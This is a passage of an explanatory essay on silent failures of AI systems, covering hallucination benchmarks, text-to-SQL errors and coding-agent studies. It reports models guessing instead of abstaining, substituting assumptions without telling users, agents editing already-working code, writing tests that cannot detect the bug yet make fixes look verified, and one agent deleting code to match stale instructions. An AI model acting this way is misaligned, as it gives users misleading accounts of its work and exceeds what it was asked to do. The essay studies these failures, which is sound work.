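| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, revised test | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, revised test | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

(Percentages may not add up to 100 because of rounding.)

The first two rows date from 2025. The GPT-5.5 figures come from a leaderboard that Artificial Analysis published in spring 2026. The figures for the two Fable models on the original test come from Artificial Analysis (2026), published in September. Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5.1, wrong answers fell from 31% to 24% of all questions but rose from 49% to 73% of failures. The same happened between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, however, both measures rose slightly because the newer model attempted more questions.

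Other recent models abstain much more than their predecessors. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy. Google's change is larger. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gives a rate of 88% for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a leaderboard for a revised set of questions, lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Gemini 4 Argon at 4%, the lowest on the leaderboard. The comparison isn't exact because the new set leaves out questions that had become too easy. But Fable 5.1 scored about the same on both sets, which suggests that the revision explains little of Google's improvement.

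Gemini 4 Argon achieved its 4% hallucination rate partly by answering fewer questions. It is not among the top three on the main score, so it scored at most 46. If *x* is the share it got right, then *x* − 0.04(1 − *x*) is at most 0.46, so *x* is at most about 48%. Argon therefore declined, or only partly answered, at least about half of the questions. A low hallucination rate alone is not much of an achievement, since a model could reach zero by never answering. On the older leaderboard from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a model with about a billion parameters had the lowest rate, 1%.

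The newest models from OpenAI and Google abstain more on difficult factual questions, after a period in which several leading models rarely abstained. Anthropic's record is mixed. Its Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 on the revised test with an accuracy of at most 66%, so at most about 18% of its answers were wrong, compared with 22% for Fable 5.1. Developers may be responding in part to tests that now penalize wrong answers. Artificial Analysis's overall ranking gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination, according to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*.

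### Are users better off?

Users of the newer models are mostly better off on these factual questions. Claude Fable 5.1 gave fewer wrong answers than Claude 4.1 Opus and also declined less, so it is the better model no matter how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Its answers were also more reliable, with 26% wrong compared with 46% for Claude 4.1 Opus, excluding answers that were only partly right. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise reported that Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 35% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on a test of factual recall, although both models had the same hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience.

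NewsGuard's figures give a closer result. If a wrong answer is *c* times as bad as a non-response, the total harm per hundred responses was 18*c* + 31 in August 2024 and 35*c* in August 2025. Users were better off in 2025 only if *c* was below about 1.8, and RoomLine's ratio was 2.24. With the July 2025 figures, the threshold rises to 13, so neither calculation is strong evidence.

The same method can compare two current models. On the revised test, Fable 5.1 gave about 17 more wrong answers per hundred questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it left about 27 fewer questions without a full answer. Fable 5.1 is better for someone who thinks a wrong answer is less than about 1.5 times as bad as no answer, and Carbon is better for everyone else. I expect most people who ask about drug doses or legal deadlines to prefer Carbon.

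One complication is that people ask more of better models. Zhou and colleagues point out that nobody used early models as calculators, because they obviously could not add. People started doing so only when models became good at it, and then they occasionally got a wrong sum. A test with fixed questions can't measure this effect, so silent errors could fall on the test and still rise in daily use.

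Counting refusals becomes a less accurate way to measure how often a system fails when a larger share of its failures is silent, even if the system itself has improved. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the original questions, so a log of refusals would show a problem with only 6.6% of them, but the model failed to give a fully correct answer to about 33%.

### What the figures imply for misread requests

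Most of these tests measure whether a model knows a fact and provide little evidence about whether it understood a request. Jackson and colleagues excluded misreadings from AA-Omniscience as far as possible by using an automated process to revise or remove ambiguous questions, whereas people rarely edit their own requests so carefully. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has several possible answers, so the process changed it to ask for a Privy Council case from 2020.

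The 5% figure for Gemini 4 Carbon and the 24% figure for Fable 5.1 are therefore not necessarily the rates at which they silently misread requests. A model that has learned to decline when it can't recall a date may not have learned to notice that "forward two hours" has two meanings, and if it finds only one, it has no reason to be uncertain.

AbstentionBench comes closer to testing for misread requests, because one of its six categories contains questions whose intent is unclear and another contains questions that lack necessary details. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models struggled in every category except questions with no known answer. In the mathematics problems, reasoning models filled gaps with invented information, which is also how an assistant misreads an incomplete request. This suggests that training which rewards only final answers can make silent misreadings of unclear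 requests more common. Direct tests of whether models ask about such requests are better evidence than any score for factual recall.

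## How does a valid database query answer the wrong question?

Database software can check that a query is valid, but it has no record of what the user wanted to know. *Text-to-SQL* systems, which use a language model to turn ordinary questions into SQL queries, can therefore return a wrong answer without an error message.

### One question, two averages

Suppose a shop has recorded two orders:

| Order | Value |
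|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 300 |

A second table lists the items. Order 1 contains a lamp, and order 2 contains a chair, a desk and a shelf. The manager asks for the average order value. A correct query needs only the first table:

`SELECT AVG(value) FROM orders`

It returns (100 + 300) / 2 = 200. But a model might join the two tables first, perhaps because an earlier question was about items:

`SELECT AVG(orders.value) FROM orders JOIN items ON items.order_id = orders.id`

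The join creates one row for each item and repeats the order's value in every row:

| Order | Value | Item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | lamp |
| 2 | 300 | chair |
| 2 | 300 | desk |
| 2 | 300 | shelf |

The average is now (100 + 300 + 300 + 300) / 4 = 250. The query is valid SQL, and 250 is the right answer to a different question, which is how much the order containing a typical item was worth. The manager would need a rough idea of the true average to suspect a mistake.

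This could be a misreading or a badly written query, and the manager can't tell which from the number. People make the same mistake. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found four cases of duplicated rows among queries that human annotators wrote as reference answers.

### Errors the database can catch

If the model misspells `value` as `vlaue`, the database stops with an error, because the table has no such column. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)*, show what can happen when developers remove such errors. They put 500 questions about an Oracle sales database to GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model. At first the model had no description of the database and had to guess the table and column names. Then they gave it the names from the database's catalogue and added a program that checked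 each column reference, corrected predictable mistakes and made the model try again when it found other mistakes.

| Outcome | Names guessed | Names supplied and checked |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 11 | 313 |
| Error message | 488 | 13 |
| Wrong result, no error | 1 | 174 |

The system became far more useful, but silent errors rose from 1 to 174, or about 35% of all questions and 93% of the remaining failures. Checking names could not catch these errors because the names were valid. Mishra and colleagues estimate that 60% to 70% of these queries left out a grouping or calculated a total or average at the wrong level, as in the shop example. Others joined tables incorrectly, or dropped or reversed a condition.

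The 35% figure depends heavily on the test. The system got about 95% of the simple and medium questions right but only 41% of the complex ones, which made up 300 of the 500. The researchers also wrote the questions themselves and used a single database with eight tables.

### Questions with several answers, or none

Some requests have no single correct query. Suppose the manager asks in mid-November for sales "last quarter", and the company's financial year starts on 1 February. The last calendar quarter was July to September, and the last financial quarter was August to October. A query for either period runs and returns a sales figure. The two periods share two months, so the figures may be similar enough that neither looks odd.

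*ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) calls a question *ambiguous* if at least two queries answer it correctly but could return different results, and *unanswerable* if no query answers it. Its examples come from a university database. "List recent courses" is ambiguous because "recent" could mean this month or this year. A request for students' emails is ambiguous because the database stores a personal and an institutional address for each student. A request for administrative staff is unanswerable because no table records them.

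Another of their unanswerable questions is which professors teach a certain course. The database has a table of teachers and a table of courses, but it doesn't record who teaches what. Both tables have a department column, so a system could join them on that and return a plausible list of names, including people who have never taught the course.

Unlike PRECISE, a language model can write a query without checking for other interpretations. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PremiseSQL*, measured how often models notice a problem with the question. They paired 1,800 ordinary questions with flawed versions, most of which GPT-5.1 produced and human reviewers checked. Some were ambiguous, some contradicted themselves, and some asked for information the database did not contain. Sixteen models received both versions with three different instructions:

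| Instruction | Noticed the flaw | Wrote a query for the original question |
|---|---|---|
| Write SQL for this question | 31.9% | 98.8% |
| The question may contain errors | 67.2% | 90.3% |
| The question contains a flaw | 93.1% | 52.3% |

With the ordinary instruction, even the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, noticed only 49% of the flaws. OpenAI's newer models did better than its older ones, with GPT-5.4 noticing 26% and GPT-6.1 Sol 42%. When models missed a flaw, they usually filled the gap with an assumption. One question was about "person with id 5", but the database had no table of persons, and a model used the table of actors without mentioning the substitution.

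Models sometimes answered even after detecting a flaw. Qwen3.5-397B detected 31.5% of the flaws under the ordinary instruction but scored only 0.054 out of 1 for withholding a misleading query, so it must often have described the problem in its explanation and supplied the query anyway. An application that runs the query and discards the explanation would make this a silent failure.

The third instruction was false for the original questions, but many models accepted it. Qwen3.5-397B wrote a query for only 0.4% of those questions, so its 97% detection rate under this instruction is weak evidence that it found the flaws itself.

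The milder warning is more realistic, but its value depends on how many questions are flawed. If 100 of every 1,000 were flawed, then on these averages the warning would help a model detect about 35 more of them, but the model would also fail to write queries for about 77 more valid questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview would do better, detecting 43 more flawed questions and failing to write queries for only 4 or 5 more valid ones.

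The warning helped least with misreadings. Models detected more than 90% of contradictions but only 24% of ambiguous questions and 19% of questions with an unclear intent. A second reading is easier to miss than a contradiction, which is visible in the question or the database. Some of these failures may be harmless, because a sensible guess at what a mildly ambiguous question means can serve users better than a refusal.

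Asking the user does not guarantee a correct query either. Sullutrone and colleagues had eight open models, with 7 billion to 122 billion parameters, talk to simulated users. The models often wrote the wrong query even after getting a useful answer to a clarifying question.

### How researchers score the answers

Many queries can answer the same question, so researchers usually compare results instead of wording. They run the generated query and a human-written reference query on a test database, and count the generated query as correct if the results match. The share of generated queries counted as correct is called *execution accuracy*.

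A wrong query can return the same result as the reference query by chance. If every order in the shop's database had the same number of items, both of the queries above would return the same average. *Seq2SQL* (2017) acknowledged this weakness, and *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (2020) proposed testing queries on a suite of databases. Sparse test data makes chance matches more likely. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) points out that many wrong queries return nothing on such data, so they match a reference query that also returns nothing.

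*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) searches for databases that expose such matches. It translates both queries into logical constraints and looks for a small database, with at most five rows per table, on which their results differ. It then runs both queries on that database to confirm the difference. For the shop's queries, two orders with different values and different numbers of items are enough to make the results differ.

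This check lowered the scores of all ten text-to-SQL systems tested on the 1,533 development questions of BIRD, a widely used benchmark, by 10 to 14 percentage points. The highest-ranked system, CSC-32B, dropped from 71.3% to 57.8% and from first place to fourth. Its score fell because 207 of its queries had matched the reference query on the official test database but were not equivalent to it.

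Most of those 207 differences were probably not the system's fault. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined a random sample of 50 and found that the generated query was wrong in 26%, the question was ambiguous in 10%, and the reference query was wrong in the rest. If the sample is representative, about 54 of the 207 were errors by CSC-32B, or 3.5% of all the questions.

One faulty reference query was supposed to find the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The annotator wrote the condition as `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`, apparently meaning to exclude both results. SQL treats `'+-'` on its own as false, so the query excluded only `'-'`. It ran without an error and returned the right birth date on the official database. Dijkstra valued formal notation for exposing mistakes, but it did not expose the annotator's mistake here.

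Jin and Zhu looked for faulty reference queries by having an AI agent flag suspicious examples and experts judge them. They found errors in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) from a selected part of BIRD, and in 76 of 121 (62.8%) from Spider 2.0-Snow, a newer benchmark with more complex queries. Their count includes ambiguous questions as well as wrong queries. In one example, the question asks about grades 1 through 12, but the reference query uses an enrolment column that also includes kindergarten.

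They then took 100 BIRD questions, corrected the 48 that needed it, and tested 16 systems again. On average, the corrections changed 16 of a system's results from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong. Some systems moved as many as nine places in the ranking. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, and from seventh place to a tie for first.

Klopfenstein and colleagues had also tested a version of CHESS, and its score fell from 64% to 52% under their stricter comparison. That comparison still treated faulty references as correct, while Jin and Zhu corrected them first. The two sets of questions differ, but the original scores were close, so much of the gap between 52% and 81% probably comes from the scoring. A published accuracy of around 65% is therefore a poor guide to how often a system is silently wrong.

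Execution accuracy can also be too strict about presentation. *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026) found that, of 930 BIRD queries counted as wrong, 627 returned the expected data plus unnecessary columns, which most users could ignore.

Even this imperfect check is unavailable outside a benchmark. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) notes that no reference query exists for a question a user has just asked. The shop's manager has only the number 250 and no reference query to check it against.

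### Interfaces for what-if questions

In *what-if analysis*, a user changes inputs, such as advertising spending, to see how a predicted outcome, such as sales, would change. In *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications*, Gathani, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write small programs for this, with sliders, a chart and a live prediction.

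They compiled 405 questions about five public datasets, covering 11 types of analysis. They adapted 181 questions by hand from earlier research and generated the other 224 with GPT-4o. For each question, they recorded the intended analysis in six parts:

- the subset of the data
- the outcome to predict
- the change to the inputs
- any constraints
- the objective, such as maximising the outcome
- the type of analysis

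Two people did this independently and at first disagreed on 179 questions, or 44%. They resolved nearly all of these disagreements by discussion and kept one intended analysis for each question. So some programs the study counts as wrong may follow a reading of the question that another careful person would have accepted.

Gathani and colleagues refined the prompt to prevent incidental coding errors, then had GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each write programs for 150 of the questions in a single pass. An automated judge compared each program with the six parts of the intended analysis. Its scores matched human scores on 90% of 40 samples.

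Execution failed for 17.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs, 20.7% of GPT-5's and 44.7% of GPT-4o's. These failures were loud because no usable interface appeared. Of the programs that rendered, 35.5% to 81.9%, depending on the model, had at least one mismatch with the intended analysis. Each model therefore failed silently on somewhere between 20% and 68% of all requests.

The most frequent mismatches concerned the objective (up to 77.5% of the questions that had one) and the constraints (up to 58.2%). Gathani and colleagues suggest this is because a program can run without stating either one, for example when it leaves out a spending limit.

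One question was how much two kinds of advertising would have to increase for sales to exceed $950,000, using only weeks in one division with fewer than 15,000 impressions from affiliates. GPT-5's interface reported that the target was out of reach and that sales could rise to $933,027 at most. Its code wrongly used the limit on affiliate impressions only to calculate starting values and based its predictions on all of the division's weeks. It also tried too few combinations of increases. The researchers' system applied the limit properly and found increases with predicted sales of $1,253,612. That prediction doesn't prove that the company could reach its target, but a manager who believed GPT-5's interface might have given up on the target for no good reason.

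Other programs answered a plainly different question. When asked to maximise the likelihood that customers would respond to a campaign, two of the three models wrote code that maximised total spending instead. An agent that ran its code and fixed every error would not catch this, because the code produced no error.

To address this, the researchers have the model first write a short specification with a named property for each part of the analysis. A conventional program then turns the specification into an interface in the same way every time. Like TQA's read-back, the specification shows how the system interpreted the question, but in a formal notation instead of English.

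Gathani and colleagues tested this with GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 on all 405 questions, producing 1,215 specifications. Only 52.4% were correct at first, even though the researchers had already corrected the type of analysis where necessary. Of the 578 incorrect specifications, 58 did not compile and 520 compiled into plausible interfaces. Constrained decoding might have prevented many of the 58 but would have done little about the 520. For example, one specification set the number of top factors to −5 instead of 5, so the interface displayed the least important factors as if they were the most important.

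Writing a specification therefore did not stop the models from misreading questions, but it lets a person find the mistake in a named property without reading the code. When people identified the kind of error and the model received instructions and examples for fixing it, the share of correct specifications rose to 80.4%, though some repairs introduced new errors. The models were much less useful for finding mistakes. They judged whether a specification contained any error with only 64% accuracy.

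The 80.4% figure depends on reviewers who knew the notation and could see the intended analysis. Gathani and colleagues did not test whether ordinary users could read a specification and spot a wrong property. They also did not compare the specifications numerically with the directly generated programs, so the study does not show how many silent errors the remedy would prevent in practice.

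## Why do coding agents submit confident wrong fixes?

Programmers use several automatic checks to make mistakes loud. A compiler translates a program into machine instructions and rejects code that breaks the language's grammar. A type checker reports operations that mix incompatible kinds of data. *Architectures of Error* (Chacón Sartori, 2025) gives the example of adding the text "1" to the number 4. Python reports that mistake only when the program reaches the faulty line, while a type checker can report it earlier. A test runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the output with what the programmer expected.

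Code can pass all three checks and still do the wrong job. Suppose someone asks a coding agent to list customers by name, meaning by surname, and the agent sorts them by first name. The code parses, and it passes the type check because both kinds of name are text. A test with Ann Adams and Ben Brown passes because the order is the same either way. A test with Ann Brown and Ben Adams could catch the mistake, but only someone already thinking about surnames would write it to expect Ben Adams first.

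This problem is older than language models. Earlier repair programs tried many small changes to the code until one passed the tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of two such programs, in which wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered right ones by orders of magnitude.

### Fifty tasks, five attempts each

Mehta's experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The agent receives an *issue*, which is a bug report or a request for a change, and the code as it was before the original programmers resolved the issue. Its patch must pass tests that the agent can't see. Some of these tests fail on the old code, and the others check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

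Mehta chose ten tasks from each of five projects and had four models attempt each task five times, which makes 250 runs per model:

| Model | Submitted a patch | Passed the tests | Submitted and failed | Tasks with five failed patches | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 32% | 7 | 53.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 20% | 4 | 78.5 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 56% | 19 | 10.5 |
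| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 81% | 33 | 28.6 |

The fourth column is the second minus the third. It is the silent error rate for someone who sees only whether the agent submitted a patch. Gemini had the lowest rate, although it submitted least often.

Mehta uses "silent semantic failure" more narrowly, for tasks on which a model submitted five patches and none passed. GPT-5 had 19 such tasks, which account for 95 of its 139 failed runs, or 68%. The other 44 failures were on tasks that GPT-5 solved at least once. Someone who ran the agent once and had no tests would get no more warning of these failures than of the other 95.

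Mehta describes Gemini as failing honestly, by abstaining, but that seems generous. On all five runs of one Matplotlib task, Gemini repeated the same search commands until it reached the 250-step limit, without ever editing the code. A simple detector for repeated commands caught all five tasks on which Gemini never submitted. Those failures were loud, but the model was apparently stuck in a loop rather than abstaining because the request was unclear.

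### Why repeated runs agreed

Mehta argues that an agent that misreads an issue tends to produce the same wrong fix on every run, so an operator could not catch the mistake by running the agent several times and checking whether the patches disagree.

The evidence comes from comparing the five failed patches for each task. On average, two of GPT-5's failed patches for the same task shared 36% of their distinct code tokens, compared with 5% for patches from different tasks. The pattern was the same for the other models and with two other similarity measures.

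However, patches from different tasks are a weak comparison, because two patches for one bug will usually edit the same file and use the same names, even if they fix the bug in different ways. A better comparison is with the model's patches in general. Mehta reports that GPT-5's patches had an average similarity between runs of 0.29 across all tasks, and an average textual similarity of 0.27 on the 19 tasks it always failed. If the two figures use the same measure, GPT-5's wrong patches were no more alike than its patches overall. The same is true of Gemini and Llama 4, but Claude's failed patches were slightly more alike than usual.

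The similarity supports the practical warning, though it doesn't prove that a fixed misreading caused these failures. Wrong patches agree with each other as much as right ones do, so an operator can't use agreement to tell them apart.

Asking a second model is not a reliable check either, because both models can fail on the same tasks. The published overlap implies that Llama 4 failed five times on about 17 of the 19 tasks that GPT-5 failed five times. If their failures were unrelated, the expected overlap would be 12 or 13, since Llama 4 failed five times on 33 of the 50 tasks. Every model failed the same eight tasks on every run. Mehta suspects that tasks like these are "interpretation traps", where the obvious reading of the issue leads away from the real fix. They might also be very difficult or have faulty tests.

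The length of a run was a weak warning sign. Shorter runs tended to go with silent failure, but the correlation was only −0.26.

### Misreadings or faulty tests?

Mehta's main example of a misreading comes from Astropy, a library for astronomers. When a user added a certain kind of array to a table, Astropy silently converted it to a special type. The original programmers fixed this by deleting the few lines that converted it. Claude and GPT-5 instead left the conversion in place and added a warning that the behaviour would change in future. They did this on all five runs, and every patch failed.

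The issue's wording makes this look much less like a mistake. Lightrun's *Consider removing auto-transform of structured column into NdarrayMixin* reproduces the text, which proposes adding a warning now and removing the code in version 5.2. The agents added the warning, but the tests required the removal. A programmer with only this text could reasonably have done the same, or asked which release the patch was for, an option the agents didn't have. The request was ambiguous, though a maintainer who wanted the code removed would still have received the wrong patch.

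Other tasks have similar problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, which were those that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4%:

- **Tests that were too narrow (35.5%).** One task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. A correct fix that uses any other name fails.
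- **Tests that were too wide (18.8%).** One issue describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three.
- **Other faults (5.1%).**

That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, without counting any faults in the 362 problems that OpenAI did not audit. If Mehta's 50 tasks were typical, about eight of them would be faulty. So some of the silent failures in the table were probably correct patches that the tests rejected.

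Faulty tests are unlikely to explain all of these failures. GPT-5 submitted a patch on every run, so its 19 failures must include the eight tasks that no model solved. For each of the remaining 11, another model passed the tests at least once, so passing was possible. This argument is weaker if models passed unfair tests because they had seen the original fixes during training. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4.5 could quote the lines that the Astropy fix deleted, including a code comment.

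OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which it then audited. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the newer benchmark's 731 tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests covered too little, so incomplete fixes could pass. Human reviewers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks.

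Agents have also improved a great deal since GPT-5, so its 44% is a poor guide to current agents. According to OpenAI, the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But if 30% of the tasks are broken, an agent that passes 80% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. It could have done so by submitting incomplete fixes, guessing correctly or relying on memory.

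### Bugs that were already fixed

Mehta tested what coding agents do when they are asked to fix a bug that has already been fixed. In ten tasks, Mehta applied the original fix before the agent started, but still gave the agent the old bug report. The agent should have found that the bug was gone and changed nothing, but every model edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of its 50 runs.

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, ran a much larger version with 200 tasks and five somewhat newer models. The agents made needless edits in 35% to 65% of cases. This counts any change to working code, including harmless ones, but not changes to tests or documentation. The wording of the instructions made a large difference. These are the shares of tasks on which two of the models correctly left the code alone:

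| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to fix the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then fix it or leave the code alone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Telling the agents to reproduce the bug did not help unless the instruction also allowed them to do nothing. Some agents confirmed that the bug was gone but edited the code anyway. More reasoning made no significant difference to GPT-5.4 mini.

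Gloaguen and colleagues think the cause is reinforcement learning on tasks that nearly always require a change. Their explanation is plausible and resembles the argument that right-or-wrong grading teaches models to guess, but they did not test their explanation by training a model differently.

Allowing Sonnet 4.6 to leave the code alone also made it more likely to skip necessary fixes. This is another silent failure if the agent reports that there is nothing to fix. In another 150 tasks, the researchers applied a faulty patch from a weaker model, so the code still needed work. Given only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 edited the code in just 29% of these tasks, compared with 35% of those where the bug was completely fixed, so whether it made a change had little to do with whether one was needed. When the instruction allowed it to leave the code alone, it edited only 19% of the half-fixed programs.

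SHRDLU could catch a false assumption by checking its own records, while a coding agent has to investigate.

### Two instructions that changed little

Mehta also gave the agent two instructions to try to prevent misreadings of real bugs. One was to state its understanding of the bug and its plan before editing anything. The other was to write and run a small failing test first.

| | Usual instructions | State the interpretation first | Write a failing test first |
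|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, passed | 65.2% | 64.8% | not tried |
| GPT-5, passed | 44.4% | 46.0% | 44.0% |

Stating the interpretation resembles a read-back, but no user read the statement, so an agent that had misread the issue could write down its misreading and carry on. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether such a statement would help a person who knew what the issue meant.

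A failing test can contain the same misreading as the fix. The agent that sorts customers by first name might write a test that expects Ann Brown before Ben Adams. The test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, which looks like success.

The test instruction reduced the number of tasks on which GPT-5 submitted five failing patches, from 19 to 16. But GPT-5 also ended six runs without a patch, and a task is not counted if even one of its five runs ends that way. The instruction seemed to help with three of the projects and hurt with the other two. Mehta suggests that in those two, writing tests used up effort on difficult tasks.

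### Tests that agents write for themselves

Agents often write and run tests without being told to, and a passing test can make a fix look correct to both the agent and the person reading its report. In *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) recorded the checks that GPT-5.6 Sol ran while fixing bugs in 110 tasks, then reran each one on the original faulty code. Of the 2,548 passing checks that they could compare, 46% also passed on the faulty code, so those checks could not have detected the bug. In their example, an agent changes a date-formatting routine that handles local conventions wrongly, then tests that the output is text, which it already was before the change.

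With the usual instructions, 23.8% of runs ended with a patch supported only by checks of this kind. These patches may still be correct, since an agent can fix a bug without proving that the fix works.

Of the 1,377 checks that failed on the faulty code, 27% also failed on the original programmers' fix. These checks tested for something specific to the agent's patch. Some may have been based on a misreading of the issue, and others may only have required a particular name or message.

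Xu and Wu then had the system report to the agent whether each passing check would also have passed on the faulty code. The share of runs supported only by uninformative checks fell to 13.6%, but the share of patches that passed the official tests rose only from 65.9% to 66.8%. Better checks evidently did not lead to better fixes. A check that distinguishes the old code from the new can still be based on a wrong idea of what the new code should do.

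In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents' tests distinguish correct from incorrect patches by other agents. They collected 82,579 patches for 619 tasks and used the official tests to label each patch correct or incorrect. They then had 12 combinations of model and agent software write new tests from the issues. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 89% of incorrect patches on average but accepted only 50% of correct ones. Claude Opus 5's tests rejected 86% of incorrect patches and accepted 67% of correct ones.

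GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result, but its tests reproduced the bug and judged every patch correctly on only 9.2% of tasks. This is a harsh standard, because each task had about 133 patches and the researchers had left out tasks where writing a test was easy. Imperfect tests can still be useful. If 60 of 100 patches were correct, then at GPT-5.6 Sol's average rates, about 30 correct patches and at most 5 incorrect ones would pass, so at least 86% of the passing patches would be correct.

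In one case, the Caddy web server failed to start when an option listed several addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a test that ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests checked. Its test also required an error message when the list was empty, which the official tests did not require. The issue specified neither requirement, so the agent's test and the official tests were based on different assumptions.

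The 86% figure depends on the test and the patch not sharing a mistake. They are more likely to share one when the same agent writes both. Wu and colleagues warn that a new test can be based on the same interpretation of the issue that produced the faulty patch. Xu and Wu cite research by Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, who found that tests written after seeing an incorrect program detect fewer faults than tests written independently.

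An agent can also make a project's existing tests useless as a check. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes runs in which a project's file of standing instructions no longer matched its code. In 20 of 80 runs, the agent Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the outdated file, removing a median of 198 lines. When the researchers restored the project's original tests after those 20 runs, the tests failed in 17. Someone who ran only the tests the agent had left in place might not have noticed a problem. When the researchers added one sentence telling agents to follow the existing code, Codex CLI never rewrote it, and it reported the conflicts it found in every run.

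### Requirements that nobody wrote down

An issue serves as a specification, although its author may have written it as a quick note to colleagues. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) lists three kinds of ambiguity that research on software requirements has found especially likely to be misread: what "and" and "or" join, what a word such as "it" refers to, and which part of a sentence a phrase describes. Designers of database interfaces struggled with all three. Eufid and Pre had to interpret such sentences with a grammar, whereas a coding agent can also look for clues in the surrounding code.

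Sometimes the code doesn't indicate what is needed either. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* found that agents left out security protections when they had to infer from the task's purpose that the code required them. More functional tests probably wouldn't help, because they don't check security.

*TestJack* (2026) looked for missing requirements in DeepSWE, a benchmark whose task descriptions were written from scratch and reviewed. It judged 29 of the 113 descriptions to be underspecified, meaning that they omitted a requirement that most of the passing models also failed to meet. In two of these tasks, every run examined had passed the official tests but failed an added test based on the reference solution.

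In one of the two, a property called `is_following_end` was supposed to be true only when automatic scrolling was on and the user had scrolled to the end, but this was missing from the description. It is debatable whether the agents misread the request, because a reference solution can include choices its author never meant as requirements. If the author did want this behaviour, one more sentence and an example would have made it clear.

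## Can users tell when a model has misread them?

In conversation, people usually discover a misunderstanding quickly, because each reply shows how the listener understood the previous remark. Suppose a manager asks a colleague for this year's turnover, and he replies, "Should I count people who retired?" She now knows he is thinking of staff who left. If she meant sales, she can say so before he does any work.

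Researchers who study conversation call such corrections *repair*. In *Repair After Next Turn*, the sociologist Emanuel Schegloff (1992) analysed cases like this one, in which a reply reveals a misunderstanding and the first speaker corrects it, often with a phrase such as "No, I mean". He considered this the last point at which people in a conversation routinely have a chance to correct a misunderstanding.

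Listeners can also raise a problem themselves. *On the division of labor in the maintenance of intersubjectivity* lists five ways to do this that Schegloff and his colleagues found in English. A listener can say "huh?", ask a question such as "who?", repeat part of what the speaker said, repeat it with a question word added, or offer her own understanding for the speaker to confirm, which is a small read-back.

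Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, counted how often listeners signal a communication problem. They found 2,053 cases in 48.5 hours of recorded informal conversation between families and friends, or about one every 1.4 minutes. The recordings covered 12 languages, including Argentine Sign Language. Listeners tended to be as specific about the problem as they could. On average, the listener's signal and the speaker's fix together were no longer than the remark that had caused the trouble.

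In these cases the listener noticed a problem, so many of them are non-understandings. The count excludes corrections by speakers who saw from a reply that they had been misunderstood, and nobody can count the misunderstandings that both people missed. But the figure shows how much checking people do without thinking about it.

### Why a finished document offers fewer chances

At the rate Dingemanse and colleagues measured, an hour of talk would contain about 43 of these signals. A manager who types one sentence to an assistant and receives a ten-page report can object only after the assistant has finished. She can ask for changes then, but the assistant may already have based dozens of choices on its first interpretation. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since some of the 43 signals would concern mishearing, which typing avoids.

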